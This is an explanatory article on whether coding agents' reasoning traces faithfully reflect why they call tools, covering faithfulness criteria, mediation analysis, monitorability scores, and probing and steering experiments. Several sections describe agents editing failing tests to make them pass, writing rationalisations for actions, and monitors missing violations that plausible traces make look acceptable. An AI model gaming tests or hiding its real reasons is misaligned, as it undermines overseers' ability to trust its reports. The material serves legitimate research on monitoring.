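# Reasoning traces before tool calls in coding agents, and whether they reveal why the agent acts

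## What happens between a coding agent's instructions and its tool call?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read files, run commands, edit code and rerun tests, often for many steps without human input. Before most of these steps, the model writes text about the problem, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. In it, the model may restate the task, weigh explanations for a bug and name the next command. Developers read traces to find out why an agent acted as it did, and AI safety researchers hope to monitor them to catch agents that cheat or do damage. Both uses assume that the reasons in the trace are the real ones. Judging that assumption requires knowing how the trace is generated, where it comes between the instructions and the action, and how much of it people outside the company that runs the model can read.

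### One step on a failing test

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers building on Claude models, gives an example in which a user writes that the login test fails after an hour of uptime and asks the agent to find out why and fix it. The agent has a tool called `edit_file`, which takes a file path and the new contents. Suppose it also has one tool for reading files and another for running shell commands.

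The model only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else, including opening files and running tests. The harness first assembles one long input. This input starts with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally never sees and that can run to hundreds of lines (Willison, 2026, *Changes to How coding agents work*). The tool definitions come next, each with a name, a description and the format of its arguments, followed by the user's message and, from the second step onwards, the record of what has happened so far.

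The software converts all of this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by an integer. The model uses these to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the input, and runs the model again, producing the trace one token at a time. For the login bug, the model might write that login credentials often expire after an hour, so the code that retries failed requests is worth checking.

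The model generates the tool call in the same way, as a further run of tokens in a fixed format that the harness recognises. In Willison's simplified illustration, the system prompt tells the model to end its turn with a tagged expression that names a weather function and a city. The harness extracts the expression, runs the function and builds a new prompt by adding the result to the end of the earlier exchange. In the login case, the first call might read `auth.py`. The file's contents come back as new input, the model writes more reasoning, and the next call edits the file. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, summarises the whole cycle as a model that runs tools in a loop until a stopping condition holds.

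An ordinary coding-agent harness parses the tool call and executes it without comparing it with the reasoning trace. It would execute the same call if the trace supported a different action, or if there were no trace, as sometimes happens. On some Claude models, a developer can force a tool call, and according to Anthropic, the response then starts with the call and contains no reasoning. Under the "adaptive" setting, which is now standard, the model can also skip reasoning on a simple request.

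### The trace as input to the call

The model first samples a trace *r* from the distribution *p*(*r* | *c*), where *c* is the context (instructions, tool definitions, files read so far and earlier results). It then samples a tool call *a* from *p*(*a* | *c*, *r*). Because the second distribution is conditioned on the trace, the trace can influence the call. For example, replacing a sentence about expired credentials with one about a slow database may make a different edit more probable. But the context is still available after the model writes the trace, so the call can also depend on something in *c* that *r* leaves out.

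Suppose the test file contains a comment that the retry code should not be changed. The trace might discuss only credential expiry, even though the agent avoids editing the retry code because of the comment. A developer who read the trace would find a sensible argument and couldn't tell from the text that the comment had influenced the edit. At one extreme, *p*(*a* | *c*, *r*) might hardly change with *r*, because the context had already settled the call. At the other, everything relevant in *c* might affect the call through the trace. A trace can be fluent and plausible in either case. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the action.

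The providers' descriptions lean towards the second picture. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* tells developers to send reasoning back unmodified during tool use because it carries the reasoning behind Claude's tool calls. This is sound advice about which data to keep, but the claim that the reasoning caused any particular call would need separate evidence. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* offers some general evidence, since it recommends giving a model its previous reasoning because performance improves. If so, traces help on average, but an average gain doesn't show which calls depended on their traces, or whether the gain came from the stated reasons or merely from the extra computation that went into writing them.

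### Looking inside the model

Since the text alone cannot settle this, some researchers study the model's computation. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The activations at one position depend on those at all earlier positions. So when the model generates the first token of `edit_file`, it can use both the words of the trace and whatever it computed while processing the test file and producing the trace, including intermediate results that no written word expresses.

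A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. A researcher could run an agent on a thousand bugs like the login failure, save the activations at the last token before each trace begins, label each run with the tool the model went on to call, and fit a linear function to predict that label. If the function predicts well on runs left out of the fitting, the activations contained information about the coming call before the first word of reasoning. This does not show that the model used the information, because the probe might rely on something that only correlates with the choice, such as the word "fix" in the bug report.

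Steering changes the same activations that a probe reads. The researcher takes a direction in the space of activations, such as the average difference between runs that ended in an edit and runs that ended in a test command, adds some multiple of it while the model is generating, and checks whether the tool call changes. A change is evidence that the direction can affect the call, which a probe cannot provide. A weakness of steering is that a large enough addition can push the model into states it would never reach in ordinary use. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so researchers outside the companies can use them only on models whose developers have published the weights, the numerical parameters learned in training.

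In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights so that the token sequences of high-scoring attempts become more probable. For code, the grader is often a test suite. If the score depends only on whether the tests pass, a reasoning trace that leads to passing code becomes more probable whether or not it accurately describes how the model produced the code.

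### From prompted to trained reasoning

The reasoning trace began as a prompting technique. In chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers introduced in 2022, a person asks the model for intermediate steps or shows it worked examples that include them. According to Macedo's summary, this improved performance on problems that models handle poorly in a single pass. The aim was better answers, and the technique could be useful for that even if the steps didn't record the model's inner workings.

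ReAct, from the same year, added tools. It alternated reasoning with actions so that each observation could shape the next thought. On the login bug, a ReAct agent would write that it should check how the code handles expired credentials, call the tool that reads `auth.py`, receive the file's contents, and write its next thought with those contents in its context. Today's agents still use this loop.

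The larger change came when companies began to train models to reason instead of only prompting them to. According to OpenAI's *Managing Function Calls With Reasoning Models*, o3 and o4-mini, two models from 2025, were trained with reinforcement learning and write a long internal chain of thought before they respond. OpenAI recommends them for Codex CLI, its coding agent. Willison counts reasoning among the big advances of that year and thinks it is particularly useful in debugging, where a model can follow function calls back towards the source of a fault and call tools along the way.

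At first, some models could reason only before they began to act. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning but could not reason between tool calls. The Claude 4 models could do so if the developer switched the feature on, but they returned summaries, so users no longer saw the original text. Current Claude models reason between tool calls automatically.

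### What a user can read, and what the model retains

A person watching an agent may see the raw trace, a summary of it, or nothing. What the model has in its input on later steps depends instead on the provider's rules about turns. A turn runs from the user's message to the model's final answer and may include dozens of tool calls. Within a turn, the large providers want developers to send the reasoning back with each tool result. In its current guide to reasoning models, OpenAI tells developers to return the reasoning items that came with a function call. Google's *Thought signatures* sets a stricter rule. A Gemini 3 model attaches an encrypted representation of its reasoning to the call, and a request that leaves it out fails with an error. Providers' rules differ more between turns. In the table, only gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of models with published weights, has a readable raw trace,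 and its rules are in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

| Models | What the user can read | Reasoning from earlier turns | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Claude models | Nothing by default; a summary on request | The API keeps it | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's hosted models | Nothing by default; a summary on request | GPT-5.6 models receive it by default; older models do not | OpenAI |
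| Gemini 3 | An encrypted signature; a summary on request | Google recommends returning it but does not check | Google |
| gpt-oss | The raw trace | The harness should drop it after the final answer | OpenAI |

The default settings in finished products can hide more of the reasoning than the table suggests. Anthropic's *settings reference* for Claude Code, its coding agent, says that reasoning is on by default for models that support it, but *UI & Display*, an unofficial guide to the same settings, reports that interactive sessions show a collapsed stub unless the user turns summaries on. The log files on the user's own machine don't reliably provide the reasoning either. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna went through his and found a 600-character signature where he had expected the reasoning. Asking the model may also fail, since Anthropic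 warns that several current models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer.

Summaries can also be missing before tool calls, where a reader of agent logs would want them. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users of o3 and o4-mini complained of empty reasoning items. One wrote that this happened quite often when the model called a tool, while summaries mostly did appear before text replies. These are anecdotes about models that OpenAI has since replaced, and they don't show how often summaries were missing.

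The retention rules affect what an agent can later report about itself. Suppose the agent has finished the login fix and the developer asks, in a new message, why it changed the retry code. An older Claude model that keeps reasoning only from the current turn no longer has the trace that preceded the edit in its input. It has to reconstruct its answer from the visible messages, calls and results, even if the answer sounds like a recollection. A model that keeps earlier reasoning can draw on the old trace, but its answer is still newly generated text.

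Reasoning can also be lost in less obvious ways. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes a reasoning item if the harness has edited anything before it, including an old tool result. Switching to another model family also removes it. If a developer using Claude toggles reasoning in the middle of a turn, the API disables reasoning for that request without returning an error. Two steps in the same log may therefore be based on quite different amounts of earlier reasoning, and the log may not make this obvious.

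### The second question of accuracy

A reader who sees only a summary of the trace has to consider whether the summary reflects the trace, as well as whether the trace reflects what produced the call. Anthropic uses a separate model to write the summary, and the model doing the work never receives it, so the summary cannot have influenced the call in the way the trace could. Anthropic says that summarisation preserves the key ideas, but outsiders cannot check this without the raw trace.

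In the login bug example, suppose the agent's raw trace shows that it considered deleting the failing test, dropped the idea, and decided to refresh the expired credential. A two-sentence summary might mention only the credential. That would explain the fix well, but it would omit the one sentence that matters to someone who wants to know how close the agent came to cheating. When a summary doesn't mention something, the reader can't tell whether the model never wrote it or the summariser left it out. A mention is somewhat better evidence that the model did write it, because something must have led the summariser to include it, although summarising models also make mistakes.

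Claude's newest models can also write progress updates between tool calls. These are short notes on what the model has just found and will do next, and Anthropic describes them as written for the person watching rather than as reasoning. In the login example, the model writes that the retry path never refreshes the expired credential and that it will edit `auth.py` next. This update appears directly before the call, where a reader would look for the reason. When summaries are switched on, updates come back in the same format as summarised reasoning, and Anthropic states that the two can't be distinguished. A developer can therefore mistake a status message, itself shortened by a summariser, for the deliberation that led to the edit.

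Researchers outside the companies can study raw traces and activations together only in open models such as gpt-oss, which are mostly smaller than the models behind commercial coding agents. For hosted models, they rely on summaries, observed behaviour, and what the companies choose to publish about traces that only the companies can read.

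## What would make a reasoning trace a true account of an action?

A developer who obtains the raw trace still has to decide what would make it true. Suppose the agent working on the login failure argues in its trace that the failing test assumes the wrong lifetime for a credential, then edits the test instead of the login code. The developer might want to know whether the argument is convincing, whether it fits the edit, whether it helped cause the edit, or whether it covers everything that mattered. A trace can pass some of these checks and fail others, and researchers have used "faithful" for more than one of them.

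### Four ways for a trace to be right

Plausibility is the easiest property to judge. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how convincing an explanation is to people, and distinguishes it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. People can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they would have to know already how the model reasoned, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. The paper was about earlier tools, such as heat maps that highlight the words a model supposedly relied on, but this argument applies to traces too.

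An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the content-word highlights more convincing and so do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Traces might likewise help a developer catch bad edits without describing how the agent chose them.

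A reader can check from the log whether the trace matches the action. If the trace ends with a plan to change `auth.py` and the next call edits the test, the plan did not determine the call. A match doesn't prove that the plan did determine it, because the model could have decided on the edit while processing the test file and then written an argument to fit.

A trace helped cause an action if a different trace would have made that action less likely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on models that write out reasoning before they act in a physical environment, sets the stricter condition that observations may affect the action only through the trace. A coding agent's design does not enforce this condition, because the tool call can also depend directly on the context.

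A trace can meet all of these criteria and still omit what influenced the action. The earlier trace could be an example, since it discussed only expired credentials and not the comment in the test file.

Faithfulness covers both the trace's causal role and the factors it names. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that faithfulness has to be a matter of degree, because every explanation loses information and critics can nearly always find a counterexample. They wanted measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

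A rationalisation is a plausible justification that does not state what caused the action. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure as post-hoc reasoning, in which a model constructs steps to justify an answer it has already reached. The justification may still be correct on engineering grounds. The test could assume the wrong credential lifetime, for example, even if the agent would have edited the test anyway.

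Shen and colleagues had two experts label more than a thousand traces from four models, on questions about logic, facts, mathematics and biology. The experts labeled 185 of the 790 traces with correct answers as unfaithful, and 204 of the 393 with wrong answers. By their judgment, then, a correct answer doesn't guarantee a faithful trace. But they relied on visible signs such as skipped steps because, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, such labels measure plausibility. The experts agreed closely, which shows that they applied the same standard, but not whether that standard matches what the models did.

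### Splitting the influence of a cue

The causal questions become clearer in the notation of the previous section, where *c* is the context, *r* the trace and *a* the action. The probability of an action is an average over all the traces that the model might write:

*p*(*a* | *c*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *c*) · *p*(*a* | *c*, *r*)

Now suppose an experimenter adds a cue, a piece of context whose influence is to be measured. Let *c*₀ be the context without the cue and *c*₁ the context with it. The total effect of the cue is *p*(*a* | *c*₁) − *p*(*a* | *c*₀), and it splits exactly into two parts:

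Through the trace: Σ [*p*(*r* | *c*₁) − *p*(*r* | *c*₀)] · *p*(*a* | *c*₀, *r*)

Direct: Σ *p*(*r* | *c*₁) · [*p*(*a* | *c*₁, *r*) − *p*(*a* | *c*₀, *r*)]

To measure how much of the cue's effect passes through the trace, the experimenter keeps the cue out of the context and pastes in traces that the model wrote when the cue was present. Any change in the action must then come from the traces. The direct effect is the further change when the experimenter puts the cue back into the context.

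Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined the first quantity and called it the natural indirect effect, using examples such as drug treatment and hiring discrimination. He noted that measuring such effects generally requires observing the same patients both with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. Measuring them in language models is much easier because an experimenter can run the same model on any combination of context and trace.

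In a hypothetical example, an agent can fix a failing test by editing either the code or the test. The cue is a line in the task description saying that the release goes out in an hour. In every trace, the agent concludes that either the test or the code is wrong, and never mentions the deadline.

| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traces concluding "the test is wrong" | 0.2 | 0.6 |
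| Share of traces concluding "the code is wrong" | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance of editing the test after "the test is wrong" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of editing the test after "the code is wrong" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Overall chance of editing the test | 0.26 | 0.66 |

The total effect of the deadline is 0.66 − 0.26 = 0.40. The part through the trace is (0.6 − 0.2) × 0.9 + (0.4 − 0.8) × 0.1 = 0.32, so four fifths of the effect passes through traces that never mention the deadline. The direct part is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. It comes entirely from runs in which the agent blames the code, because the deadline makes the agent more likely to edit the test in those runs.

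The four-fifths figure depends partly on the choice of method. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) sets out two exact ways to divide a total effect. The method not used above measures the direct part first, using the traces written without the deadline, which gives 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. That leaves 0.24, or three fifths of the total, for the part through the trace. The answers differ because the trace's conclusion matters less when the deadline is present. The conclusion raises the chance of a test edit from 0.3 to 0.9 with the deadline, and from 0.1 to 0.9 without it.

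Adding 0.32 from one division to 0.16 from the other gives 0.48, which is more than the whole effect. Pearl showed that his direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear models, but not necessarily in others. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts an extreme case in which a drug activates a protein in the body, and neither has any effect without the other. The direct and indirect effects are therefore both zero, even though the treatment works.

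Real traces can run to hundreds of words, and two with the same conclusion may affect the next tool call differently. Sorting traces by conclusion can therefore make an influence seem to bypass the trace when it passes through the wording. The influence that passes through the trace includes any effect of the extra computation used to generate it, as well as the effect of the stated reasons.

### Does omitting the cue make a trace unfaithful?

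Many experiments on faithfulness use what could be called a cue-mention criterion. The experimenter adds a hint towards a particular answer, keeps the runs in which the model switches to that answer, and counts a trace as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. In the invented example, every trace before a test edit caused by the deadline would count as unfaithful, because none mentions the deadline. Separating direct from indirect effects gives a more mixed result, since most of the deadline's influence passed through the written reasoning.

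How far people should trust traces depends partly on the choice of criterion. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that the rationales from current techniques can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Zaman and Srivastava (ACL 2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that much of the evidence for unfaithfulness comes from tests of whether traces mention hints. They think these tests wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful, since any short text has to leave out some of what influenced the answer.

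Zaman and Srivastava gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with hints. One hint attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, another put the answer in metadata, and the third marked answers with black squares. By the cue-mention criterion, at least 80% of the traces from runs where the model switched its answer were unfaithful, in line with earlier work. The researchers then examined these supposedly unfaithful traces with other measures.

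One measure replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings, more than 20% of the traces passed, and the rate reached 60% for one model with the black-squares hint. So some traces that didn't mention the hint still affected the answer. In many of the settings, though, most answers stayed the same without the trace.

Another measure involves training the model to forget a single step of its reasoning, then checking whether its answer changes. For one of the models, at least half of the testable traces contained a step whose removal from the model's knowledge changed the answer. This evidence is harder to interpret because the test applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without the trace, and the final check uses no trace. The test can therefore show that the answer depends on the model's stored knowledge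 behind a step, but not that it depends on writing the step. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) adds that training a model to forget irrelevant facts or scrambled text also produces substantial scores.

The mediation results bear more directly on the question. Zaman and Srivastava calculated Pearl's direct and indirect effects for traces that did not mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets, so the hint changed the traces and the traces changed the answers. Generally, the direct effect was larger than the indirect effect with the metadata, which gave the answer outright, and smaller with the black squares.

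Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of several traces would mention the hint. For one model given the professor hint, this chance rose to close to 0.9 with sixteen traces. They take the rise as a sign that single traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if every trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, sixteen traces would already give 0.89. In that case, a developer who read only the one trace before an edit would usually see no mention of the hint. For the metadata and black-square hints, extra traces barely raised the chance.

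The experiments tested single answers without tools, and only part of the work covered larger models. For Qwen-3-32B, a model trained to reason, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning that the traces it generated with the hint made the hinted answer less probable. The language model used to detect mentions of the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava reran the three-dots and forgetting tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

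A cue can also change a trace without being named in it. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats an influential early hint experiment as evidence against the simple picture in which a question affects the answer only through the trace. It argues that the hint changed the answers without appearing in any trace, so the experiment held the trace approximately constant. That inference would fail in the deadline example, where no trace mentions the deadline but the share of traces concluding that the test is wrong triples.

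*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) sets three requirements for a faithful trace. The trace should leave little uncertainty about the answer, the prompt should add almost no information once the trace is known, and changing the trace should change the answer. The second requirement is called completeness. None of the three requires the trace to name anything in particular. If the 0.3 in the table were 0.1, the traces would be complete without ever mentioning the deadline, because the deadline would affect the edit only through them.

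The two approaches can agree. Jia and colleagues compared two open models on runs in which a hint changed the answer. One model acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of traces and the other in 54.3%. Measures based on uncertainty and on how sensitive the answer was to each part of the input ranked the two models in the same order, but a measure based on blocking the model's access to the trace reversed the order. Two models are too few to show how often the approaches agree.

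Zaman and Srivastava have a good case that omitting a cue doesn't prove the trace had no effect on the action. How much the omission matters to a developer depends on the cue. If the cue were a changelog entry about a new credential lifetime, and the trace used the new lifetime without citing the file, the developer would lose very little. If the cue is a deadline, the developer can check the argument about credentials but has no way to learn that the agent would probably have fixed the code if there had been no deadline. The omissions could differ in this way even if both cues had the same effect size. The deadline trace is best described as partly faithful, since it gives a step that led to the edit but omits what made that step so likely.

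### Monitorability

For many safety purposes, a trace doesn't have to be a full account. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports experiments suggesting that traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor models, even if they don't always contain everything relevant to a decision.

Monitorability is how well an observer who reads the trace can detect a specified behaviour, such as editing a test to make it pass. The observer, or monitor, is often another language model. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) treats monitorability as a property of the model under observation, but any measured score also depends on the monitor. A weak monitor might miss a behaviour that an expert would detect from the same trace.

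Researchers often report a score called g-mean², which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. In its basic form, it is the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate. A monitor that flags 80% of the runs with cheating and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run has a true-negative rate of 0, so it scores 0. The name comes from the geometric mean, which is the square root of this product. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports the geometric mean itself for some of its tests.

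G-mean² multiplies the detection rate by the share of negative cases correctly left unflagged, so a change that produces both more detections and more false alarms may barely raise it. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared nudges that were stated outright with ones that were only implied. In one setting, stating the nudge raised the detection rate by 11 points but raised g-mean² only from 0.486 to 0.496.

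Cue experiments need a modified score. When an agent edits the test with the deadline present, nobody can tell from that one run whether it would have done so anyway, as *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains for hinted answers in general. Researchers instead calculate *R*, the total effect of the cue divided by the rate of the behaviour when the cue is present. In the deadline example, *R* is 0.40 / 0.66, or about 0.61, so at least 61% of the test edits would not have happened without the deadline. The modified score is

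g-mean² = min(1, TPR / *R*) × √(TNR₁ × TNR₀)

where TPR is the share of test edits made with the deadline present that the monitor attributes to it. TNR₁ is the share of runs it correctly clears when the deadline is present but the agent leaves the test alone, and TNR₀ is the share it clears when there is no deadline.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li et al., 2026) shows that the first factor is only an upper limit on the share of cue-caused actions the monitor catches. Suppose the monitor attributes half of the test edits to the deadline. If as many of its flags as possible fall on deadline-caused edits, it catches 0.5 / 0.61, or about 82%, of them. If its flags fall on the other edits first, it catches only about 18%. Even unlimited runs of the experiment could not distinguish these cases. The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. In one of the paper's comparisons, which used a version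 of the score without TNR₀, the same training raised the score by 12 points with the upper limit and lowered it by 6 with the lower one.

A monitorability score, whether good or poor, doesn't establish whether a reasoning trace is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested both cases with open models. In the first study, a model analysed code for security flaws. Removing an activation direction linked to identifying a vulnerability changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random directions changed 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated step played some causal role.

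A jury of three OpenAI models then judged the analyses, with access to the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. It matched the human labels in 42% of cases, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. In one case the jury accepted a false claim that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow. They would not, because the functions that measure and copy the string stop at the same null character. The jury failed despite having all the relevant information, so its failure is weak evidence of whether the trace was faithful.

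In Li and colleagues' other study, which used hints attributed to an authority, the monitor correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones on a small set of cases. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the result doesn't show that the trace helped.

A monitor can also miss more violations when it sees an agent's reasoning trace. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, reports a test by the UK's AI safety institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security exercise. The monitor missed 19% of the records containing a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. Plausible reasoning may have made the violations look acceptable, but OpenAI's published account gives neither a cause nor the number of records. The result therefore doesn't show how often seeing the trace coincides with such a large loss of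 detection.

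## Is the tool chosen before the reasoning begins?

A reasoning trace can help cause a tool call only if the choice has not already been made when the model starts writing. In 2026, several groups looked for such early choices in the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any text.

### Predicting a call from the last token of the prompt

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model calls a tool at all, using two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Their main benchmark, Nvidia's When2Call, pairs each user request with a list of tools, which may be empty. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or admit that no tool fits. Their second benchmark combined two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one with simple requests that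 a tool can serve and one with requests that none of the available tools match.

The researchers let each model reason and act as usual, recorded whether it called a tool, and saved its activations at nine positions, from the last prompt token to the first token after the trace. They trained a separate probe for each position and sampled layer. Each probe computes *ŷ* = σ(**w** · **x**), the estimated probability that the run ends in a tool call. Here **x** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of learned weights, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

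They scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run with a tool call than to a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0.95 doesn't mean the probe classifies 95% of runs correctly, because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the runs, not on the score threshold that separates "call" from "no call".

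At the last prompt token, the probe at the best layer scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The score was clearly lower about 5% of the way into the trace, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the reasoning introduces uncertainty, but the dip could also come from the measurement. The last prompt token comes at the same point in every run, while the token 5% of the way into a trace may be any word in any sentence. The probe therefore has to detect the tool choice among activations that vary for many other reasons.

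The early probe agreed with the probe at the end of the trace in over 80% of runs, and the late probe matched the model's actual choice almost perfectly. In the remaining runs, the early prediction was wrong, either because the reasoning changed the outcome or because the early probe missed a choice that was already there.

### Pushing the choice the other way

The researchers then used steering to test whether the model relies on what the probe detects. They averaged the activations at the last prompt token over runs that ended in a tool call (**μ**₊) and over runs that did not (**μ**₋), then computed the difference **v** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋. As the model ran, they added α**v** to its activations at one layer. A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call, and a negative α pushes it away from one.

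The strengths (α) were 4, 8 and 12, or 10, 20 and 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the activations were much larger. These values are large, since α = 1 would already move the average example with no tool call to the position of the average example with one.

For each combination, the researchers took 100 new runs with a tool call and tried to remove the call, then took 100 without one and tried to add it. The table shows how many runs flipped at the strongest setting. Qwen3-4B can also answer without a trace, but GLM-Z1-9B could not in this set-up.

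| Model and benchmark | Call removed, with a trace | Call removed, no trace | Call added, with a trace | Call added, no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | – | 21% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | – | 79% | – |

The paper's breakdown of the 49% figure lists 45 flipped runs out of 100. At the weakest setting, Qwen3-4B flipped in only 6% to 16% of runs with a trace. A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no runs, so the flips don't come from general disruption.

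In all eight comparisons, the runs that flipped had produced longer traces before any steering than the runs that resisted. On When2Call, Qwen3-4B's original traces averaged 537 tokens in the runs where steering removed the tool call, against 208 in the runs where it kept the call. Steering may therefore have mostly flipped decisions that were already close.

In one example, a user asks the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasons that no listed tool can play music and tells the user so. With α = 12, its reasoning includes the same mismatch, but then suggests that the user might be requesting the song through the volume function and concludes that the correct action is to set the volume to 100. The model then makes that call. In another example, steering in the opposite direction suppresses a call. When asked for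 a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model normally searches immediately. With the call suppressed, its reasoning questions whether the city needs a state after it, and the model writes almost three times as much and asks the user for more details.

The researchers had two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare the steered and unsteered responses and assign each pair to one of six categories. The judges agreed on 161 of the runs in which steering added a call. In 156 of these, they found that the model either invented support, such as a default value or an intention the user never expressed, or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it with a weak argument. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the model often rationalises a flip in its trace instead of resisting it.

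The traces do show that a model can write a fluent case for an action imposed on it from outside. The proportion of invented support is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had originally not called a tool for these requests, often when no tool fitted, and so there were few valid reasons to give for a call. Even a bad argument can also cause an action. If the steering first distorted the argument about the volume function, and that argument then led to the call, the trace helped produce the action.

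### Reading the prompt or making a choice?

Before the first reasoning token, a model's activations depend only on the prompt. If a probe can predict the tool call from those activations, then the call is predictable from the prompt, which would often be true even if the model chose the tool later. For example, anyone could predict a shell call when a developer types "run the test suite" and the agent has a shell tool.

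One check is a text-only baseline, a classifier trained to predict the same label from the prompt's text, without the activations. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has done more than process the prompt. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no such baseline, and the prompts in their benchmarks contain many clues to the label. A When2Call prompt with an empty tool list is unlikely to lead to a call. On BFCL, a classifier could predict many of the labels correctly by checking whether the request and the tool descriptions share a subject.

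The baseline did matter in a related experiment. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied which tool a request needs rather than whether it needs one. For each tool, they averaged a model's activations over requests that call for it, then matched each new request to the closest average. On BFCL, this method identified the right tool for 53% to 74% of requests across three instruction-tuned models. A small text encoder given only the request, without the list of tools, identified the right tool for 81%.

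The same paper shows more clearly that information readable from a model's activations need not be a choice the model has made. The base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, wrote the correct tool for only 3% of the requests, even though the right tool could be identified from its activations 75% of the time. Supplying the opening of the tool call didn't help it write the correct name. The activations evidently contained what the request was about, but the model failed to turn that into a call.

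Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found a similar gap between whether a model needs a tool and whether it uses one. They had four models from the Qwen and Llama families answer each question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as unnecessary if the model got all ten answers right, and as necessary otherwise. They then offered a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions, and recorded whether the model used it. The models either used a tool they didn't need or didn't use one they needed in 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic cases and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual ones.

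Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to call it when needed on 39.0%. A model counts as needing the tool even if it answers correctly without it nine times out of ten. This strict definition explains part of the mismatch, but not the unnecessary calls.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both often worked, though need was harder to predict on factual questions. At the last prompt token, in the late layers that determine the next word, the two sets of probe weights were nearly orthogonal, so shifting the model's activations along one direction leaves the reading along the other almost unchanged. The weights were also nearly orthogonal in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, where their similarity at the final layer was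 −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for facts, on a scale from −1 to 1. Shifting activations along the call direction corrected between 66.2% and 100% of the mistaken choices in the two models they steered.

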